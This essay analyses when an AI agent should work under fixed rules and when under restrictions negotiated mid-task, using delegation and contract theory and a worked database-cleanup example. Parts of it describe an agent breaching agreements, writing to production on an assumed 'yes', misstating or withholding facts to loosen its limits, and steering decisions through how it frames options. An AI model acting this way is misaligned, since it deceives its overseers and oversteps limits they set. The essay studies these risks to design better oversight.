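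Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, turn incompleteness into a theorem about groups of self-interested agents. They sort all possible situations into cells, where a contract can't distinguish between situations in the same cell. Let $A^*(\omega)$ be the joint actions that are best for the group in situation $\omega$. A cell $P$ is "incontractible" if no joint action is best in all its situations:

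$$\bigcap_{\omega\in P}A^*(\omega)=\emptyset.$$

Any single set of terms for such a cell is wrong in some situations. Huang and colleagues then assume that, under any available contract, there is a real chance of reaching one of these situations where no equilibrium among self-interested agents is a best joint action. Every contract therefore falls short of the best possible total payoff, on average, by at least some fixed positive amount.

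The theorem's conclusion is close to its assumption, so the theorem is only as convincing as the claim that real contracts are this coarse. Huang and colleagues concede that it fails where a contract can distinguish everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. Still, the idea of cells helps explain what a mid-task agreement can add. The rule "no production writes" puts days with a sound backup and days with a faulty one in the same cell, while an agreement made after checking the backup can treat them differently. The theorem doesn't favour negotiation in general, because negotiated terms also fail to distinguish some relevant cases. Huang and colleagues instead conclude that developers should build agents that care about others' payoffs.

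### Rules as stored agreements

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from contractualism, the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Real negotiation is slow, so they treat rules as stored results of earlier agreements, which take little effort to apply and are reliable while the facts behind them hold. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has been invited to a New Year's party and is happy for it to run late, the ban no longer serves the people it protects.

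They also give a general condition for when to bargain afresh. An agent has several methods $m$ for reaching a decision, such as following a rule, simulating a negotiation or holding a real one. Method $m$ leads to an arrangement $x_m$, which improves person $i$'s position by $\Delta u_i(x_m)$ and costs $C(m,x_m)$ in time, computing and questions. The agent should choose the method that solves

$$\max_m\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\Bigr].$$

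Negotiation is worthwhile when the information it brings out improves the result by more than it costs.

Levine and colleagues tested this by prompting four models on 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule. In one, the agent could open a protected file on a shared drive when nobody could reach the owner. When told to apply rules, the models did well on easy cases and badly on hard ones, where breaking the rule would benefit everybody. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. When told to choose a method first, they had high accuracy and wrote an intermediate amount of text.

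These results only weakly support negotiated restrictions. The researchers had labelled the answer with the greatest mutual benefit as correct, which favoured the prompt that told models to look for mutual benefit. More importantly, nobody in the cases agreed to anything. An agent that writes to production because the teammate "would have said yes" has broken the midday agreement, however well it simulated the teammate.

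### What mid-task information is worth

The economic theory of delegation concerns how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you but wants something slightly different. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that without payments the problem reduces to choosing a set of permitted actions. Bengt Holmström introduced the standard model in 1977, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out its simplest version.

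The length of the pause in the database job is a good example. The agent clears the archive faster while the reporting job is paused, but a longer pause delays everyone's reports. Suppose the right length, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 hour. The agent can tell what $\theta$ is from the archive, but the teammate can't. The agent prefers $\theta+0.2$, which is 12 minutes too long. The company's loss from a pause of length $a$ is $(a-\theta)^2$, so a pause that is too long is as bad as one that is too short by the same amount, and large errors are much worse than small ones.

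A habit of putting the task slightly ahead of everything else would be enough to produce this preference, even in an agent that isn't scheming. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda.

With full discretion, the agent always overshoots by 0.2, so the loss is $0.2^2=0.04$. Now let the company cap the pause at $c$. The agent takes its preferred pause when $\theta$ is below $c-0.2$ and stops at the cap otherwise. The expected loss is

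$$L(c)=0.04\,(c-0.2)+\int_{c-0.2}^{1}(\theta-c)^2\,d\theta=0.04\,(c-0.2)+\frac{(1-c)^3+0.2^3}{3}.$$

Setting the derivative, $0.04-(1-c)^2$, to zero gives $c=0.8$, or 48 minutes, and a loss of 0.0293. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a formula in which the best cap is the company's favourite action averaged over the days when the cap matters. Here the cap matters when the right pause is between 36 and 60 minutes, and the average over that range is 48.

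Next, suppose the teammate and the agent can both look up the size of the archive during the job. A small archive means that the right pause is under half an hour, and a large one means that it is longer. For a large archive, the best cap is still 48 minutes. For a small one, the same formula gives 18 minutes, the average of 6 and 30. The expected loss on small-archive days is then

$$2\left[0.04\times 0.1+\frac{0.2^3+0.2^3}{3}\right]\approx 0.0187,$$

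where the 2 appears because $\theta$ is now spread over half an hour instead of a whole one. The loss on large-archive days is also 0.0187.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always pause for exactly 30 minutes | 0.0833 |
| Full discretion | 0.0400 |
| Fixed cap of 48 minutes | 0.0293 |
| Cap of 18 or 48 minutes, depending on the archive | 0.0187 |

The worst arrangement is a fixed rule that orders a 30-minute pause every day. It removes the agent's bias but also wastes everything the agent knows, and it does twice as much harm as no restriction. A good fixed rule leaves the agent room to adjust.

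All the benefit of negotiating comes from small-archive days, when the lower cap reduces the loss from 0.04 to 0.0187. On large-archive days the parties also negotiate, but they end up with the cap they would have had anyway. Averaged over both kinds of day, negotiating reduces the loss by 0.0107.

That saving depends heavily on how far the agent's preference is from the company's:

| Agent's preferred excess | Full discretion | Best fixed cap | Negotiated caps | Saved by negotiating |
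|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0013 |
| 12 minutes | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0187 | 0.0107 |
| 18 minutes | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0208 | 0.0332 |

For a bias of $b$ hours, up to a quarter of an hour, negotiating the restriction instead of using a fixed rule lowers the loss by $\tfrac43 b^3$. Halving the bias cuts this benefit to an eighth, so a company with a well-aligned agent gains little by negotiating over matters of this kind. Reducing the bias can also be better than any cap. An agent that overshoots by 6 minutes causes a loss of 0.01 with no restriction, while one that overshoots by 12 minutes causes a loss of 0.0187 even under the negotiated caps. This fits Huang and colleagues' case for working on agents' motives as well as their contracts.

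### Breaches and the cost of asking

So far, the agent has kept every agreement and the conversation has cost nothing. Let negotiating cost 0.005, an eighth of the loss from full discretion, and let the agent ignore the agreement with probability $p$ and do as it likes. Compared with a fixed cap that software enforces perfectly, the negotiated caps are better when

$$(1-p)\times 0.0187+p\times 0.04+0.005<0.0293,$$

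which means $p$ below about 27%.

The 27% figure comes from invented numbers and is mainly useful for showing which assumptions change it. In the model, an agent that breaches the agreement only takes a pause 12 minutes too long. If a breach instead caused a loss of 0.4, ten times as much, the negotiated caps would beat the fixed rule only if $p$ were below about 1.5%. That is lower than any breach rate Sajja and colleagues measured for language models in their main comparisons, even when they told the models not to breach first. For deletions that nobody can undo, an enforced rule is better than an unenforced promise unless the rule is a very bad fit.

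A fixed rule and an agreement can also be equally easy to break. Suppose the agent keeps either one with the same probability $q$ and otherwise has full discretion. The breaches then cost the same under both, and negotiation is better whenever its cost is below

$$0.0107\,q.$$

At a cost of 0.005, $q$ has to be at least 47% for negotiation to beat the fixed rule. If an agent ignores most restrictions, negotiation is pointless, but the fixed rule is nearly pointless too.

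Often there is no fixed rule to compare a negotiated restriction with. At midday on the day of the cleanup, the company had no rule about unchecked backups, so without an agreement the agent would have had full discretion. In the model, the negotiated caps beat full discretion as long as the agent breaks them less than about 77% of the time. A teammate who spots a risk that no rule covers should therefore ask for a restriction, even from a fairly unreliable agent, and then consider whether stopping the work would be safer.

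### When the agent can misstate the facts

The lower cap works only if both parties can look up the size of the archive. If only the agent can see it, the teammate has to ask, and the agent does better by always answering "large". When the right pause is under 6 minutes, the answer makes no difference, because even the 18-minute cap allows the pause the agent wants. On every other small-archive day, "large" gets the agent a longer pause. The cap is then 48 minutes every day, as under the fixed rule, and the conversation adds 0.005 to the loss, for a total of $0.0293+0.005=0.0343$.

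Anesi and Seidmann cite a proof by Melumad and Shibano that no other procedure does better for the company than the best set of permitted actions. The teammate therefore could not improve on the 48-minute cap by asking for a written justification, offering a menu of terms or holding several rounds of talks. The result assumes that the agent answers strategically and that the company can neither check its answers nor pay it for good ones. If the agent reports the archive honestly despite wanting a longer pause, the negotiated caps work without any checking.

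Checking can be useful even if it misses some false claims. If the teammate catches a fraction $d$ of false claims and then applies the 18-minute cap, negotiating saves $0.0107\,d$ before overhead. With an overhead of 0.005, the teammate has to catch at least 47% of false claims for negotiating to break even.

An agent can also get a looser restriction by saying nothing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave a gap in a contract because raising it would reveal something that weakens their position, and that an AI system expecting humans to rewrite its goals might withhold information for the same reason. If the cap is 48 minutes unless somebody mentions a small archive, the agent can keep the 48 minutes by not mentioning it. The company can avoid this by making 18 minutes the default and requiring the agent to show that the archive is large. The agent then has a reason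 to produce the evidence, and the teammate has to check it only on large-archive days. This halves the average cost of negotiating to 0.0025, provided the agent doesn't make claims it can't support.

The agent may shape the result of a negotiation even when it tells the truth. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. If the agent offers "pause reporting for 48 minutes or finish tomorrow", the teammate may never think of an 18-minute pause. The teammate can ask the agent for options but should also suggest at least one of their own.

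Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility of treating an agent's willingness to ask for human input as a sign that it is well aligned, since a misaligned agent loses more when a human intervenes. They also note that an agent could ask often about matters where it already agrees with the human and act alone where it doesn't. For example, a teammate who receives ten questions about archive tables learns nothing from them about how the agent treats production.

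### Who finds out?

Negotiation uses what the parties learn during the job, so it depends on someone making the effort to learn. In Ball and Gao's version of the model, the agent starts out uninformed and decides how hard to look for information. An agent with little discretion has little to gain from knowing more, so a tight cap can leave everyone uninformed. When the bias is small enough, Ball and Gao propose forbidding the choice an uninformed agent would prefer. For the reporting job, that is a pause of around 42 minutes, the 30-minute average plus the agent's extra 12. Without that option, the agent has more reason to examine the archive and find out whether the pause should be short or long.

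Anesi and Seidmann find another reason to forbid intermediate actions when there are only a few possible situations. In their example, a jury unsure whether a defendant committed murder is tempted to settle on manslaughter. Judges therefore tell juries to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. Similarly, a database agent that is unsure about the backup might delete half the production records as a compromise. The ban on all production writes rules this out, whereas a cap on the number of deletions would not.

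These arguments depend on the agent responding to incentives within the job. A language model may examine the archive just because it is instructed to, and a company can write that instruction more easily than it can design a set of permitted pauses with a gap in it.

### Fixed limits with negotiation inside them

A company can combine a fixed rule with a negotiated restriction. Suppose software enforces the 48-minute cap every day, and the teammate and the agent negotiate the 18-minute cap when the archive is small. If the agent breaks the agreement, it still can't exceed 48 minutes. The combination is better than the fixed cap alone as long as the agent breaks the agreement no more than about 53% of the time, compared with about 27% for the negotiated cap without the enforced one. Even if the agent breaks every agreement, the company loses no more than the time spent negotiating.

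Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, describe contracts of this form between people. The parties rule out some outcomes at the start and bargain freely over the rest later. A loose contract rules out little, which keeps the parties flexible but may discourage them from investing effort that later bargaining could waste. A tight contract protects that effort but leads to some bad outcomes. Similarly, the teammate would be less willing to spend an hour comparing the backup with the production tables if the agent could reopen the question of production writes halfway through.

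The company should set the outer limit in a permission that neither the teammate nor the agent can change, because otherwise the two could agree to waive it. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) shows that the parties' freedom to scrap a contract and write a new one severely limits what a built-in procedure for revising it can achieve.

Trade law has a similar arrangement. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) explains that governments in the World Trade Organization may set tariffs as they please below a negotiated cap, and must go through the burdensome process of verifying that circumstances justify a higher tariff only when they want to exceed it. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) reaches a related design for a principal who has no idea how often each situation will arise. The agent follows a default unless circumstances pass a threshold,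 and then has some discretion.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec takes the same approach. A user and an assistant can negotiate a scope of autonomy, but it can't include anything a root-level rule forbids. Root-level rules are mostly prohibitions, and OpenAI says it adds one only when it considers the rule necessary across the full range of developers and users. If two root-level rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

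### The nearest experiments

Huang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, though it had no human participants and no condition in which an outsider fixed the rules. In one part, five models played a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt in which each player also chose how much effort to make. The contracts could not detect effort. The table shows how well pairs reached the best joint outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some models had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and others had none about whose payoff to pursue.

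| Contract | Dilemma, told to be selfish | Dilemma, not told | Stag hunt, told to be selfish | Stag hunt, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 15 | 28 |
| In words, not enforced | 10 | 89 | 17 | 94 |
| In code, enforced | 39 | 87 | 32 | 82 |

Models instructed to be selfish mostly kept to the enforced contracts but saved effort where enforcement couldn't detect it. A fixed rule with the same gap would presumably have had the same effect. For models without that instruction, an unenforced agreement worked about as well as an enforced one. This suggests that negotiating can help a company that writes its own agent's instructions, even when no software enforces the result. A third set of models, told to maximise the group's payoff, scored at least 97 on average with or without a contract.

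The results were less encouraging in the other part, where groups of models fished from a shared pond and could vote for a contract capping the catch. When the pond refilled at a known rate, they could have written the ideal cap, but they set it far too low. In groups with no cooperative members, efficiency was 0.65 with enforced contracts and 0.84 without, although fish stocks lasted longer with contracts (8.3 months versus 6.2). When a contract was clearly inefficient, the models renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds.

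The delegation model assumes that people and agents change the cap when they learn something new. If agents keep following a negotiated emergency restriction after the emergency has passed, it becomes a fixed rule that nobody designed carefully. The person then has to propose a change, or the agreement needs an expiry time that forces a new discussion.

To compare the approaches directly, researchers would give people and agents the same jobs under a fixed rule, a negotiated restriction, and negotiation inside a fixed limit. They would enforce all three equally well and count the time spent talking. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Levine and colleagues attempted this, so the case for any of the three rests mainly on theory.

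### Three tasks

According to the theory, a fixed rule is better when the right limit hardly varies between jobs, when only the agent can see what has changed, or when a breach does permanent damage and software can enforce the rule but not the agreement. By the same theory, negotiation is better when the right limit changes for reasons both sides can check, and the agent is likely enough to comply that the better limit is worth the time spent negotiating it.

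An agent that answers 2,000 customer emails a day should have a fixed rule against sending one customer's details to another. The right limit is the same for every email, and discussing each one for twenty seconds would take eleven hours a day. Nobody can take back details once they reach a stranger's inbox. Software can check each reply by comparing its account numbers with the recipient's own. If the agent argues for an exception, someone has more likely tricked it than given it a good reason.

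**Analysing a survey.** An analyst asks an agent to find out from a survey why customers leave. An hour in, the agent notices that half of the questionnaires listed the answers to question 12 in reverse order. The two agree that the agent won't use question 12 until the analyst finds out who received which version. Negotiation is clearly better here because no rule written in advance would mention question 12, and a general ban on doubtful data would exclude too much or leave the agent to decide what counts as doubtful. The analyst can confirm the problem by comparing two questionnaires instead of taking the agent's word for it. If the agent uses the question anyway, the analyst can see this in its code and run the analysis again.

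Cleaning up the database needs a fixed rule against deleting production records without a sound backup, but other restrictions can be negotiated within that limit. The rule should be fixed because such a deletion can cause permanent damage, the danger is the same every month, and the permission system can block it. The length of the reporting pause, however, depends on the archive, and whether the agent may write to the log table depends on what else is using it that day. The teammate and the agent can settle those two points in a few messages, and a mistake about either would cause only inconvenience.

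On the day of the midday agreement, the company had no rule against production writes, so the teammate was right to negotiate a restriction. The company can then store that restriction as a rule, as Levine and colleagues describe. Next month the ban will be in the permission system before the agent starts, and the teammate and the agent can use their midday conversation to discuss how long to pause the reports.
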